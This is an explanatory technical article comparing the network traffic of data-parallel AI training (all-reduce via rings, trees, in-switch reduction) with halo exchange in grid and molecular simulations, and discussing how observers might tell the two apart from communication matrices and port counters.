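# All-reduce and halo exchange: telling AI training from scientific simulation by network traffic

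## How parallel jobs communicate, and why their traffic is studied

All-reduce and halo exchange are two patterns in which the processors of a large computer exchange data while working on a single job. In an all-reduce, every processor contributes an array of numbers and receives the combined array, usually the sum. In a halo exchange, each processor trades a thin layer of boundary values with the few processors that hold adjacent parts of a simulated region. Neural network training relies heavily on all-reduce, while most simulations of things like weather or fluid flow rely on halo exchange. The two patterns load the network between the processors differently, so an observer of the traffic can try to infer what kind of job is running. This inference uses the job's network signature, which describes which processors exchange data, how much, and when.

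### Why one job needs many processors

Large jobs need more memory than a single processor has, and would take too long to run on one. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the saved state of a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) at 980 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) common in such training, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the state would fill more than twelve. Time is the harder limit. Meta's Llama 3 took about 54 days to train on 16,000 H100s, and a single H100 with enough memory would have needed more than 2,000 years.

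Simulations grow in the same way. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) ran HPCG, a benchmark that solves the kind of equation system many simulations produce, on a grid of about 56 billion points. The problem filled 40 terabytes of memory across 784 GPUs.

Dividing a job among processors creates traffic because the processors need each other's results. A grid simulation gives each processor one patch of the grid, and the next value at any point depends on the current values at neighboring points. At the edge of a patch, some of those neighbors belong to another processor, so the two processors have to swap edge values before either can continue. In data parallelism, the basic form of parallel training, each processor or group of processors holds a copy of the model and works through different examples. Each copy produces its own gradient, an array with one entry per parameter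 that indicates how to change that parameter. To stay identical, the copies must all apply the same combined gradient, so the processors have to sum the gradients from every copy at each update.

### Ranks, messages and collectives

Programmers use a communication library to handle the cables and switches. Most simulation codes use the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard from 1994 that several competing libraries implement. The MPI Forum (2025) released version 5.0 in June 2025. Most AI training on NVIDIA hardware uses the NVIDIA Collective Communication Library (NCCL), which specializes in moving data between GPUs.

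A rank is a numbered process in a parallel job, counting from 0. AI training usually has one rank per GPU. The numbers apply only within a group of processes, called a "communicator" in both MPI and NCCL, and one process can belong to several groups with a different number in each. Training jobs make heavy use of these overlapping groups. In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs that formed two groups of four for one kind of exchange and four groups of two for another.

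The simplest communication is a point-to-point message, which one rank sends and one other rank receives. A collective is an operation involving every rank in a group. Suppose four ranks hold four numbers each. The table shows what each rank starts with and what it receives from each collective.

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
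| Broadcast from rank 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All-reduce (sum) | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 |
| Reduce-scatter (sum) | 1111 | 2222 | 3333 | 4444 |
| All-gather, applied to the reduce-scatter's output | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 |
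| All-to-all | 1, 10, 100, 1000 | 2, 20, 200, 2000 | 3, 30, 300, 3000 | 4, 40, 400, 4000 |

A broadcast copies one rank's array to every other rank. An all-reduce adds the arrays position by position, so the first entry of the result is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1000. A reduce-scatter computes the same sums but leaves each rank with only one piece of the result. An all-gather collects one piece from every rank and gives every rank the full set. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*, a page of the NCCL user guide, notes that a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather is equivalent to an all-reduce. Some training software calls the two operations separately, at different points in a training step. In an all-to-all, each rank cuts its array into blocks and sends a different block to each other rank, with no adding, so rank 2, for instance, ends up with every rank's third number.

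### The communication matrix

A communication matrix is a table whose entry (i, j) is the number of bytes or messages that rank i sent to rank j. Row i shows how much rank i sent to each rank, and column j shows how much rank j received from each.

Take four ranks that each simulate one stretch of a metal rod, in order from left to right. Each rank sends one message to each neighbor:

| From \ to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
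|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the same four ranks perform an all-to-all, with one message per pair in each direction, the matrix fills up:

| From \ to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With four ranks, the neighbor exchange takes six messages, compared with twelve when every rank sends to every other. With 1,000 ranks, the counts are 1,998 and 999,000, and the neighbor exchange leaves more than 99.8 percent of the matrix empty.

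The band along the diagonal depends on how the ranks are numbered. If the programmer assigned successive stretches of the rod to ranks 0, 2, 1 and 3, rank 0 would exchange data with rank 2, and rank 1 with rank 3. The band would break up, although the physics and the amount of traffic would be unchanged. The number of partners per rank stays the same when ranks are renumbered, so it is a more reliable feature than the pattern in the matrix. A matrix also has no time axis, so if it counts bytes, a thousand small messages spread over an hour can look the same as one large burst.

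Analysts usually compute the matrix from a trace, a log of timestamped events for each process. The matrix is a standard view among performance engineers, but when *Pipit* (Bhatele, Dhakal and colleagues, 2023) compared six existing trace tools, only two could draw it.

### The operation called and the messages sent

A program that needs a sum across ranks calls all-reduce in a single line. The call determines the result but not the messages. The MPI Forum advises library writers that they could build every collective out of point-to-point messages and a few auxiliary functions, and there are many ways to do so. Here are three for the all-reduce in the example above:

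| Method | Who sends to whom | Messages | Numbers sent in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Ranks 1 to 3 send their arrays to rank 0, which adds them up and sends the sum back | 6 | 24 |
| Direct | Every rank sends its whole array to every other rank, and each does its own adding | 12 | 48 |
| Ring | Every rank passes single numbers to the next rank only, and rank 3 passes to rank 0 | 24 | 24 |

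All three methods leave 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 on every rank, but their matrices have little in common. The central method fills only the first row and the first column. The direct method fills every entry off the diagonal, as an all-to-all does. The ring fills four entries, three of which are also nonzero in the matrix for the metal rod. The network traffic of an all-reduce can therefore look much like that of a halo exchange, even though an all-reduce combines data from every rank.

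Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Demystifying NCCL* that the NCCL library chooses an algorithm for each call while the job runs, typically a ring or a tree, depending on factors such as message size and the layout of the machine. McClure, Cohen and colleagues (2025) simulated training traffic with two matrices, the full all-to-all and a "permutation" in which each node sends to exactly one other node and receives from exactly one. They judged these two representative of many ways of running the collectives. A ring, for example, is a permutation. In some networks, the switches can also do part of the summing, so the ranks exchange less data.

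The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *MPI for Scalable Computing* (Guo, Raffenetti and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial from Argonne National Laboratory, shows a halo exchange programmed first with point-to-point messages and then with one call to `MPI_Alltoallv`, a version of all-to-all that allows blocks of different sizes. A rank can set the blocks for everyone except its neighbors to zero length, so a log of calls would list an all-to-all where the network carries only neighbor traffic.

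The library version can also affect whether an all-to-all exchange appears in a log as point-to-point messages or as a collective. NCCL 2.19.1, the version Hu and colleagues analyzed, had no all-to-all call, so programs built the exchange from a batch of sends and receives. NVIDIA's current guide lists all-to-all as a separate operation.

### The layers of a GPU cluster

Whether a message crosses the network depends on which servers the ranks run on. One example is SAKURAONE, the Japanese cluster on which Konishi and colleagues ran their benchmark. It has 100 servers with eight H100 GPUs each.

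Inside a server, the GPUs communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection. On the H100 servers that Devraj and colleagues used, NVLink could carry 450 gigabytes per second between two GPUs. Data leaves a SAKURAONE server through network cards. Each server has eight cards for GPU traffic, one next to each GPU, and each card runs at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, a ninth of the NVLink figure. Storage traffic has its own cards and network, so reading training data or saving a model does not mix with the collectives.

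The cards plug into leaf switches, the network's lowest layer of switches. SAKURAONE has sixteen, split into two sets of eight, and each set serves one part of the cluster, called a "pod". Above them, eight spine switches connect all the leaf switches to one another. The wiring is "rail-optimized", which Duan and colleagues explain means that GPUs in the same position in different servers share a leaf switch. A message from GPU 3 in one server to GPU 3 in another server of the same pod crosses a single switch, while a message to the other pod goes up to a spine switch and down again. Larger clusters add core switches above the spine layer to join many pods.

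Shared supercomputers use variations of this scheme. Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, describe Leonardo, a European machine with four GPUs per server. Its servers form groups of 180, each with 18 leaf and 18 spine switches, and the spine switches also connect the groups to each other. In Alps, another of their test systems, each switch connects directly to endpoints, to switches in its own group and to switches in other groups, so there is no separate spine layer.

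When traffic is measured at the switches, the important boundary is the edge of the NVLink domain, the set of GPUs that NVLink connects. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that in a cluster with eight GPUs per domain, any group larger than eight crosses the network. Smaller groups can stay inside a domain, where their traffic adds nothing to the counters on a leaf switch. If all ranks of the four-rank ring are in one server, the switches carry none of its traffic. If ranks 0 and 1 are in one server and ranks 2 and 3 in another, the communication matrix is the same, but half the traffic crosses the network: the messages from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 0.

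NVLink domains are also growing. Raffi and colleagues tested a rack in which 72 GPUs share one domain, and Devraj and colleagues cite product roadmaps for domains of up to 1,152 GPUs. A training job that fits inside such a domain could complete every all-reduce without sending any gradients through a leaf switch. However, Hu and colleagues note that on some servers with several CPU sockets, NCCL may send data between two GPUs in the same server out through one network card and back in through another.

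### Who wants to identify jobs

Cluster operators study traffic mainly to find out why a job is slow. As Duan and colleagues observe, a failing link or a lagging GPU can slow a whole training run without crashing it, because no rank can finish an all-reduce until the last one has contributed. Healthy hardware also loses time waiting. Across some 300,000 collectives, Devraj and colleagues found that GPUs with identical work reached the same operation hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In an eight-GPU server, the waiting could take up nearly 40 percent of communication time in one common form of training. Knowing the type of job helps an operator judge which delays are normal. Computing centers also want to detect misuse without reading their users' code, such as when a group uses computing time granted for climate modeling to mine cryptocurrency or train a commercial chatbot. More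 recently, interest has also come from proposals to verify limits on AI training, because traffic records could help an inspector check that a job declared as a simulation really is one.

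## All-reduce traffic in data-parallel training

Data-parallel training repeats one step many thousands of times. Every step sends almost the same number of bytes between the same GPUs, because the amount depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the training data.

### One training step

In the forward pass, each GPU runs its share of the examples through its copy of the model and computes how wrong the output is. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and computes each layer's gradient. An all-reduce then sums the gradients from all copies, and each GPU divides the sum by the number of copies. It uses this average to update its weights (another name for the parameters), then moves on to new examples. The forward pass and the update need almost nothing from other GPUs, so in plain data parallelism the all-reduce accounts for nearly all the traffic between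 them.

Synchronization can start before the backward pass ends, because the last layer's gradient is ready first and does not change while the GPU works on earlier layers. Training software collects finished gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce for each bucket once it is full. PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, has a default bucket size of 25 megabytes, so a model with 16 gigabytes of gradients needs more than 600 all-reduces per step. Most of them run while the GPU is still computing. The final bucket holds the gradients of the first layers, so its all-reduce has no computation left to overlap with, and the GPU has to wait for the result before it can finish the update.

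All copies of the model have the same parameters, so every rank contributes a gradient array of the same length, whatever examples it processed. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this array, the payload, by multiplying the number of parameters by the bytes per value. For 8 billion parameters and 2-byte gradients, the payload is 16 gigabytes. Some training runs sum gradients as 4-byte numbers for accuracy, which doubles the payload. The resulting network traffic also depends on the all-reduce algorithm and on where the GPUs are.

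### The ring

For large arrays, NCCL normally uses the ring algorithm, in which each rank sends only to the next rank in the ring. If N ranks each hold an array of S bytes, each rank cuts its array into N chunks of S/N bytes.

In the earlier example, the four ranks have arrays that start with 1, 10, 100 and 1000. Rank 0 sends its 1 to rank 1, which adds 10 and sends 11 to rank 2. Rank 2 adds 100 and sends 111 to rank 3, which adds 1000 to get the final sum, 1111. This takes three rounds, and passing 1111 on to ranks 0, 1 and 2 takes three more. The other three chunks are summed and passed on in the same way at the same time, each starting from a different rank, so every rank sends exactly one chunk in every round.

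With N ranks, completing the sums takes N − 1 rounds, which amount to a reduce-scatter. Distributing them takes another N − 1, which amount to an all-gather. Each rank therefore sends

2(N − 1) × S/N = 2(N − 1)/N × S bytes.

Hu and colleagues list 2N − 1 steps for this algorithm in NCCL, but in the last one the GPUs only receive, so the number of sends agrees. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, give the same volume for purely data-parallel training. For the 16-gigabyte payload, the formula works out as follows:

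| Ranks | Rounds | Chunk size | Sent per rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| 8 | 14 | 2 GB | 28 GB |
| 64 | 126 | 250 MB | 31.5 GB |
| 1,024 | 2,046 | 15.6 MB | 31.97 GB |

Adding ranks increases the number of rounds but shrinks the chunks, so the volume per rank approaches 2S from below. Going from 64 ranks to 1,024 raises that volume by only 1.5 percent, although the total over all ranks grows sixteenfold. Someone who could measure everything one GPU sends in a step could therefore estimate the size of the gradient array, which is about half that amount, but would learn very little about how many GPUs take part.

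The chunk sizes in the table assume a single all-reduce over the whole array. Splitting the array into buckets leaves the total traffic unchanged but makes the messages much smaller. For example, a 25-megabyte bucket on 64 ranks gives chunks of about 0.4 megabytes. NCCL also cuts large chunks into pieces to fit its buffer slots, which hold 512 kibibytes each by default for large transfers. Message size on the network therefore depends more on software settings than on the model.

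### Eight servers of eight GPUs

If the 64 GPUs sit in eight servers, each GPU still sends 31.5 gigabytes per step, but much of this traffic can stay on NVLink. In a ring that passes through all eight GPUs of one server before going on to the next, seven of every eight hops are internal, so only one GPU per server sends its 31.5 gigabytes over the network. If the ranks were numbered so that every hop went to a different server, each server would send 252 gigabytes over the network, 31.5 from each of its eight GPUs.

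NCCL also runs several rings at once, called channels, each handling a separate part of the array. Hu and colleagues explain that each channel's traffic can leave the server through a different network card. With eight channels on eight cards, each card would carry about 3.9 of the 31.5 gigabytes.

Another approach is to reduce inside each server first. The eight GPUs of a server perform a reduce-scatter, which leaves each with a 2-gigabyte piece of the server's sum. Each GPU then performs an all-reduce with the seven GPUs that hold the same piece in the other servers, and sends 2 × 7/8 × 2 = 3.5 gigabytes over the network. An all-gather inside each server completes the operation. Each GPU also sends 14 gigabytes over NVLink in each of the two internal operations. Its total is 31.5 gigabytes, the same as in the flat ring, but only a ninth of that crosses the network. A network card that runs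 at 50 gigabytes per second sends the 3.5 gigabytes in 0.07 seconds.

*Node-Aware Improvements to Allreduce* describes a variant in which one process per server collects the server's sum, exchanges it with its counterparts on other servers, and passes the result back to the other processes on its own server. If the eight leading GPUs, one per server, used a ring, each would send 28 gigabytes over the network, and the other seven GPUs in its server would send nothing over it.

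| Method | Leaves each server | Busiest card |
|---|---|---|
| Ring with every hop between servers | 252 GB | 31.5 GB |
| Ring through one server at a time, one channel | 31.5 GB | 31.5 GB |
| Ring through one server at a time, eight channels | 31.5 GB | 3.9 GB |
| Reduction inside servers, then all GPUs exchange | 28 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Reduction inside servers, then one GPU per server exchanges | 28 GB | 28 GB |

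All five methods compute the same sums for the same model, but the load on the busiest card varies by a factor of nine between them. Any estimate of model size from network traffic therefore needs to account for the route the data takes.

### Sharded data parallelism

Plain data parallelism keeps the whole model and the optimizer state (the running averages that the update rule needs) on every GPU. Sharded data parallelism saves memory by storing only 1/N of this data on each of the N GPUs. Two common implementations are PyTorch's Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) and Microsoft's ZeRO.

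A rank still needs all of a layer's parameters to compute with that layer. The ranks all-gather them shortly before the layer's turn in the forward pass, discard them afterwards, and gather them again for the backward pass. A reduce-scatter then sums the layer's gradients and gives each rank the sum for the part it stores, which is all it needs to update that part.

Each of these operations is half of a ring all-reduce, with N − 1 sends of S/N bytes. If parameters and gradients use the same number of bytes per value, two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter add up to

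3(N − 1)/N × S bytes.

For 8 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, that is 47.25 gigabytes per GPU, 1.5 times the volume of plain data parallelism. If each GPU has enough memory to keep the gathered parameters until the backward pass, it can skip one all-gather, which brings the volume back to 31.5 gigabytes.

Full sharding also weakens the contrast between quiet and busy phases. In plain data parallelism, the network is nearly idle during the forward pass, but with full sharding, all-gathers run throughout it.

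The operations are repetitive because the layers of a language model mostly have the same shape. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) traced Llama 8B training with 16-way data parallelism on four servers. Each GPU took part in 202 collectives per step, which fell into only 15 kinds when sorted by type, algorithm, data size and other settings. Twelve kinds were ring operations of different sizes, and three were tree operations that each combined a tiny amount of data.

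### Trees and recursive doubling

A ring is slow for small arrays because each round has to wait for the one before. On 64 ranks, summing even a single number takes 126 rounds if the library sends it around the ring twice. NCCL can also use a tree. The ranks at the ends of the branches send their arrays to their parents. Each parent adds its own array and passes the sum upward until the root has the total, which then travels back down. The number of rounds grows with the height of the tree, and doubling the number of servers adds only about one level.

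In a single tree, some ranks would send more data than others. A leaf sends its array once, while a rank with a parent and two children sends one array up and two down. NCCL evens this out with two trees that each carry half the data, arranged so that a rank in the middle of one is a leaf in the other. Such a rank sends three half-arrays in one tree and one in the other, for a total of 2S, almost the same as in the ring. The trees branch only between servers, and the GPUs inside each server form a chain.

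In tests on 16 servers of the Alps supercomputer, Hu and colleagues found that rings were faster for large messages and trees for small ones. That fits the Llama trace, where most of the data went by ring. NCCL's fastest protocol for short messages doubles the number of bytes on the wire, because it adds a 4-byte flag to every 4 bytes of data. Large transfers have little overhead. McClure and colleagues, for example, simulated packets with 62 bytes of header for 4,096 bytes of data.

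MPI libraries commonly use recursive doubling for small arrays. In the first round, each rank swaps whole arrays with a partner and adds the two, so both have the sum of two arrays. Each rank then swaps this sum with a rank from another pair, which gives the sum of four, and so on. Sixty-four ranks finish in six rounds, compared with 126 for the ring. But each rank sends a full array in every round, which would total 96 gigabytes per GPU for the 16-gigabyte payload. The method suits the single numbers that simulations often sum, such as a total error.

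Rabenseifner's algorithm combines a low volume with few rounds. Partners exchange half the array in one round, a quarter in the next, then an eighth, until each rank has one finished chunk. The ranks then reverse the process to collect the full result. On 64 ranks this takes twelve rounds, and each rank sends 31.5 gigabytes, as in the ring.

### Who sends to whom

The table below shows how many numbers each rank sends, and to which ranks, when four ranks sum arrays of four numbers. The tree column is for four ranks in one server, where NCCL's tree is a chain.

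| Sender | Ring | Tree inside a server | Recursive doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 0 | 6 to rank 1 | 4 to rank 1 | 4 each to ranks 1 and 2 |
| Rank 1 | 6 to rank 2 | 4 each to ranks 0 and 2 | 4 each to ranks 0 and 3 |
| Rank 2 | 6 to rank 3 | 4 each to ranks 1 and 3 | 4 each to ranks 0 and 3 |
| Rank 3 | 6 to rank 0 | 4 to rank 2 | 4 each to ranks 1 and 2 |

In the communication matrix, the ring appears as a line just beside the diagonal, plus one corner entry for the last rank's messages to the first. Li and colleagues also describe the matrix of purely data-parallel training as a diagonal line.

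The ring's matrix differs from the metal rod's mainly in direction. Neighbors in the rod send each other equal amounts, while a ring carries data one way. In NCCL's transfers over InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers, the reverse path carries only small control messages that signal a free buffer. An analyst can see this difference only in records that include destinations. A port counter would count as many bytes in as out in both cases, since every rank in the ring receives as much as it sends. Direction also doesn't distinguish the two patterns if a job runs on only two servers, because each is then the other's successor. The ring order can differ between channels, so a rank may have several successors.

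The tree algorithm removes the difference in direction. The chain in the table has entries in exactly the same places as the metal rod, with equal amounts both ways and one partner for each end rank. *Snoopie* (2026), a tool that visualizes traffic between GPUs, shows this pattern in an actual run. When NCCL performed an all-reduce on eight GPUs with the tree algorithm, the traffic formed a chain in which GPUs 0 and 7 handled less data than the others. With the ring algorithm, all eight handled nearly the same amount.

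Recursive doubling can produce the same pattern of communication partners as a three-dimensional simulation. On 64 ranks, it gives each rank six partners. A simulation that divides its region into 4 × 4 × 4 blocks, wraps around at the edges and exchanges data across block faces has the same pattern, apart from the numbering of the ranks. An analyst would have to use message sizes or timing to tell the two jobs apart.

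### Sums inside the switches

NVIDIA's Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) sums arrays inside network switches. Servers send their arrays to a tree of switches. Each switch adds what it receives and passes one sum upward, and the top switch sends the total back down. Each participant sends and receives S bytes, however many others there are. In the 64-GPU example, if each server first did a reduce-scatter internally, each GPU would send 2 gigabytes into the network instead of 3.5.

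Ramesh, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable MPI Collectives using SHARP*, tested the method on up to 7,861 servers of Frontera, a Texas supercomputer. All-reduce took as little as a fifth of the time it took without help from the switches. The tests used messages of at most 2,048 bytes, so they do not show how much the method speeds up all-reduce for gradients. NCCL supports SHARP for all-reduce and can also sum data inside a server's NVLink switches.

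With in-switch reduction, ranks exchange data with switches rather than with each other. A matrix of network traffic between ranks would therefore miss the all-reduce entirely, although the ports would be just as busy at the same moments.

### Equal, simultaneous and periodic transfers

All of these algorithms except the trees and the single-leader variant give every rank about the same amount to send. McClure, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Ofan*, add that the ranks run the same library on the same kind of network card and begin each collective at roughly the same time. They show that this regularity can overload some downstream links if a switch assigns packets to its outgoing ports in simple rotation. Packets from equally fast senders arrive in the same order in every cycle, so each sender's packets keep leaving through the same port.

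The ranks look synchronized over a whole step, but not necessarily over single buckets. The gaps of hundreds to thousands of microseconds that Devraj and colleagues found are short compared with the 0.07 seconds it takes to transfer 3.5 gigabytes. But in the same example, a card would take only about a tenth of a millisecond to transfer its share of the network traffic for one 25-megabyte bucket.

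The period depends mainly on how much each GPU computes between synchronizations. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (word fragment), and an H100 might perform 400 trillion operations per second. If each GPU processes 16,384 tokens per step, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about two seconds of computation, about two thirds of it in the backward pass. Without buckets, the network would carry one 0.07-second burst every two seconds. Buckets would spread the same bytes over much of the backward pass as hundreds of shorter bursts, followed by a quiet forward pass.

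The operator of a training job can change this rhythm through gradient accumulation, in which each GPU processes several batches and adds up their gradients before synchronizing. Accumulating four batches instead of one would lengthen the period to about eight seconds, but each synchronization would still move the same number of bytes.

### Measurements of real training traffic

In production traces, communication takes up a large part of many training steps. Li and colleagues analyzed traces of five unnamed models that a partner company trained on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication's maximum share of step time ranged from 20 to 55 percent across the models. They also recorded one GPU's outgoing traffic during a training step of a 145-billion-parameter model. The traffic switched on and off at regular intervals, but nearly all of it came from splitting individual layers across GPUs, not from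 gradients. Bonato and colleagues' trace-based model of the data-parallel Llama 8B job gave a step time of about 0.84 seconds.

Operators of large networks describe the same pattern. According to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a summary of a talk on Alibaba's network for training language models, each server produces a small number of periodic bursts at rates such as 400 gigabits per second. Ordinary cloud computing produces millions of small flows, typically below 10 gigabits per second. According to slides presented to an IEEE standards group in 2024, the gradient bursts occur in the backward pass, and the same pairs of machines communicate each time. *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects* (2026) tests how networks perform under such traffic by imitating it with bursts of collectives separated by idle intervals.

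The number of flows need not match the number of communicating pairs. Duan and colleagues report that when Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, its library opened 16 network flows between two GPUs instead of one. This let the network spread the load over more paths. Traffic to one ring neighbor could therefore appear to a monitor as 16 parallel transfers.

Network simulation studies also measure how regular training traffic is. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) reports that data-parallel flows are gigabytes in size and that traces from real jobs were in a steady state, with stable transmission, 98.82 percent of the time. Skipping the steady periods made the simulator run 120 times faster on a GPT model, with an average error of 1 percent in flow duration. In *HyGra*, Wang, Wu and colleagues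 (2026) simulate the steady periods in less detail instead of skipping them, and report speedups of up to 15.4 times.

An observer can detect more of this rhythm when the equipment takes readings more often. Konishi and colleagues read the network cards' byte counters on SAKURAONE about once a minute. In the busiest minute of a job on 64 servers, each of the eight GPU network ports on the server with the highest peak averaged about 22.6 gigabytes per second, out of a possible 100 counting both directions. The equal load on the eight ports fits the uniform pattern, but averaging over a minute hid the bursts. In the 8-billion-parameter example, one-minute readings would make 30 synchronizations look like a constant flow of 1.75 gigabytes per second out of each card.

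Traffic was less even in a job on 32 servers. Six ports reached about 18.9 gigabytes per second and two only about 8.0. The GPUs' internal connections showed the same imbalance, with two GPUs at roughly 8.5 gigabytes per second and the other six at about 20.3, so a faulty network counter is unlikely to be the cause. A test that expected equal traffic on every port would have missed this job, even though it ran on a cluster that a single project was using to develop language models.

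## Halo exchange in grid and particle simulations

Dividing a simulated space among ranks, as in the metal rod example, is called domain decomposition. Each rank's traffic depends on the surface area of its region, while its memory use and computation depend on the region's volume, so a rank usually sends only a small fraction of the data it holds.

### Ghost cells

A grid simulation stores a few numbers, such as pressure and velocity, for every cell of a grid and advances them in small time steps. The update rule for a cell, called a stencil, uses the cell's own values and those of cells nearby. For heat spreading through a block of metal, a simple stencil is

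new value = old value + k × (sum of the six adjacent cells − 6 × old value),

where k depends on the metal, the cell size and the length of the time step.

To apply this rule at the edges of its region, each rank surrounds the region with ghost cells, which hold copies of the other ranks' outermost values. These copies go out of date with every update, so the ranks have to refresh them before the next one, in a step called the halo exchange.

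A cubic block with n cells per side has n² cells on each of its six faces. Its rank therefore sends

6 × n² × layers × variables × bytes per value.

A rank that holds a block with 512 cells per side, one layer of ghost cells and five 8-byte variables sends 10.5 megabytes per face, or 62.9 megabytes per time step across all six faces. The block takes up 5.4 gigabytes, so the rank sends about 1.2 percent of its data each step. A network card running at 50 gigabytes per second sends the 62.9 megabytes in 1.3 milliseconds.

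A stencil that reaches two cells away needs two layers of ghost cells, which doubles the volume of data sent. Some programs also exchange halos several times per step. The fluid-flow program described in *Towards Heterogeneous Exascale CFD with a Single Fortran Code Base* (2026) exchanges them at every stage of a Runge–Kutta method, which builds up each time step from several intermediate ones. With four stages, the 512-cell block would send 252 megabytes per step. Other programs exchange less often. In the wave simulation of *Communication Strategy Selection for Multi-GPU 3D FDTD* (2026), each GPU can fetch a deeper halo and then advance several steps on its own, but it repeats some of its neighbors' work.

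On a fixed grid, each process's communication partners and message sizes stay the same from step to step, so regular repetition is as typical of simulations as it is of AI training. A program can also set up its messages once and reuse them. *Persistent and Partitioned MPI for Stencil Communication* (2025) found that this sped up the largest halo exchanges by 21 percent in tests on 4,096 processes.

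### Six neighbors or twenty-six

A rank needs data from only six neighbors if the stencil uses only cells that share a face. If the stencil also uses diagonal neighbors, the rank needs values from the twelve blocks that touch its own only along an edge and the eight that touch it only at a corner, for a total of 26 neighbors. In the 512-cell example, an edge message is 20.5 kilobytes and a corner message is 40 bytes, so the twenty extra messages together add 0.4 percent to the data volume.

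LULESH, a shock-wave test program from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses both patterns. *Unstructured Hydrodynamics on Spatial Dataflow Architectures* (Luczynski, Ben-Nun and colleagues, 2026) explains that LULESH stores some values per cell and others per node, a point where cells meet. A node at the corner of a block can belong to eight ranks at once, so a rank sends node values to 26 neighbors but cell values to only six.

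A program can also fill all of a rank's ghost cells with six messages per rank. The ranks exchange along one axis at a time, and each exchange after the first includes ghost cells already received. Corner values arrive after three hops. This sends the same total number of bytes as 26 messages, but each rank has only six partners. An observer therefore can't tell from the partner count which stencil a program uses.

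### Atoms near a boundary

Molecular dynamics programs simulate the motion of atoms and compute short-range forces only between atoms closer than a cutoff distance, often about one nanometer. Each rank owns the atoms in its region and also needs the positions of outside atoms within the cutoff distance of that region, so the halo is a layer of space instead of a layer of cells.

In GROMACS, one of the most widely used of these programs, ranks send boundary atoms along the z axis, then y, then x, forwarding atoms that have to go further (Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues, 2025, *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange*). The boundary atoms are sent in only one direction along each axis, so three messages usually bring a rank the atoms it needs from seven neighboring regions. After computing the forces, the ranks send the forces on the borrowed atoms back along the same route. The traffic between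 two neighbors is therefore about equal in both directions over a full step.

At about 100 atoms per cubic nanometer, a rank with 100,000 atoms of water covers a cube 10 nanometers wide. With a one-nanometer cutoff, the halo extends this to an 11-nanometer cube and adds about 33,100 atoms. At three 4-byte coordinates per atom, the halo coordinates total 0.4 megabytes, and the forces sent back total the same. Doijade and colleagues found that speed peaks near 20,000 atoms per GPU. At that size, the halo would have about 12,100 atoms, or 61 percent as many as the rank owns.

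These small exchanges happen in quick succession. At peak speed, GROMACS takes 100 to 200 microseconds per step, so it could complete at least 10,000 steps in the two seconds that one training step takes in the 8-billion-parameter example. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) reports about 1,000 steps per second for LAMMPS, another widely used program, with two of the three force models tested. With the third, which models chemical reactions, no machine exceeded 100 steps per second.

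Force models based on neural networks can make the halo impractically large. In *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026), the cutoff is 0.6 nanometers, but the four-layer network passes information across four cutoffs. As a result, the halo held about 62,000 atoms per rank in a system of 74,000. Instead of domain decomposition, the paper's program uses NCCL collectives to gather data on all atoms onto every rank.

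### Bands in the communication matrix

Suppose 64 ranks form a 4 × 4 × 4 arrangement of blocks, numbered along x first, then y, then z. A rank's number differs from its neighbors' by 1 along x, 4 along y and 16 along z. The communication matrix therefore has three pairs of diagonal bands, 1, 4 and 16 places from the main diagonal. The bands in each pair are symmetric because neighbors send each other equal amounts.

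The bands have gaps. For example, rank 3 ends one row and rank 4 starts the next, so they do not exchange data. If the simulated region wraps around at the edges, rank 3 exchanges with rank 0 instead, and more bands appear at distances of 3, 12 and 48. The same rule gives the band distances for a grid of any size. *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025), a report on an Argonne supercomputer, includes a LAMMPS run with 254 billion atoms on 96 × 96 × 96 ranks. If those ranks were numbered in the same way, the halo exchange would produce bands at distances of 1, 96 and 9,216 in a matrix with nearly 885,000 rows.

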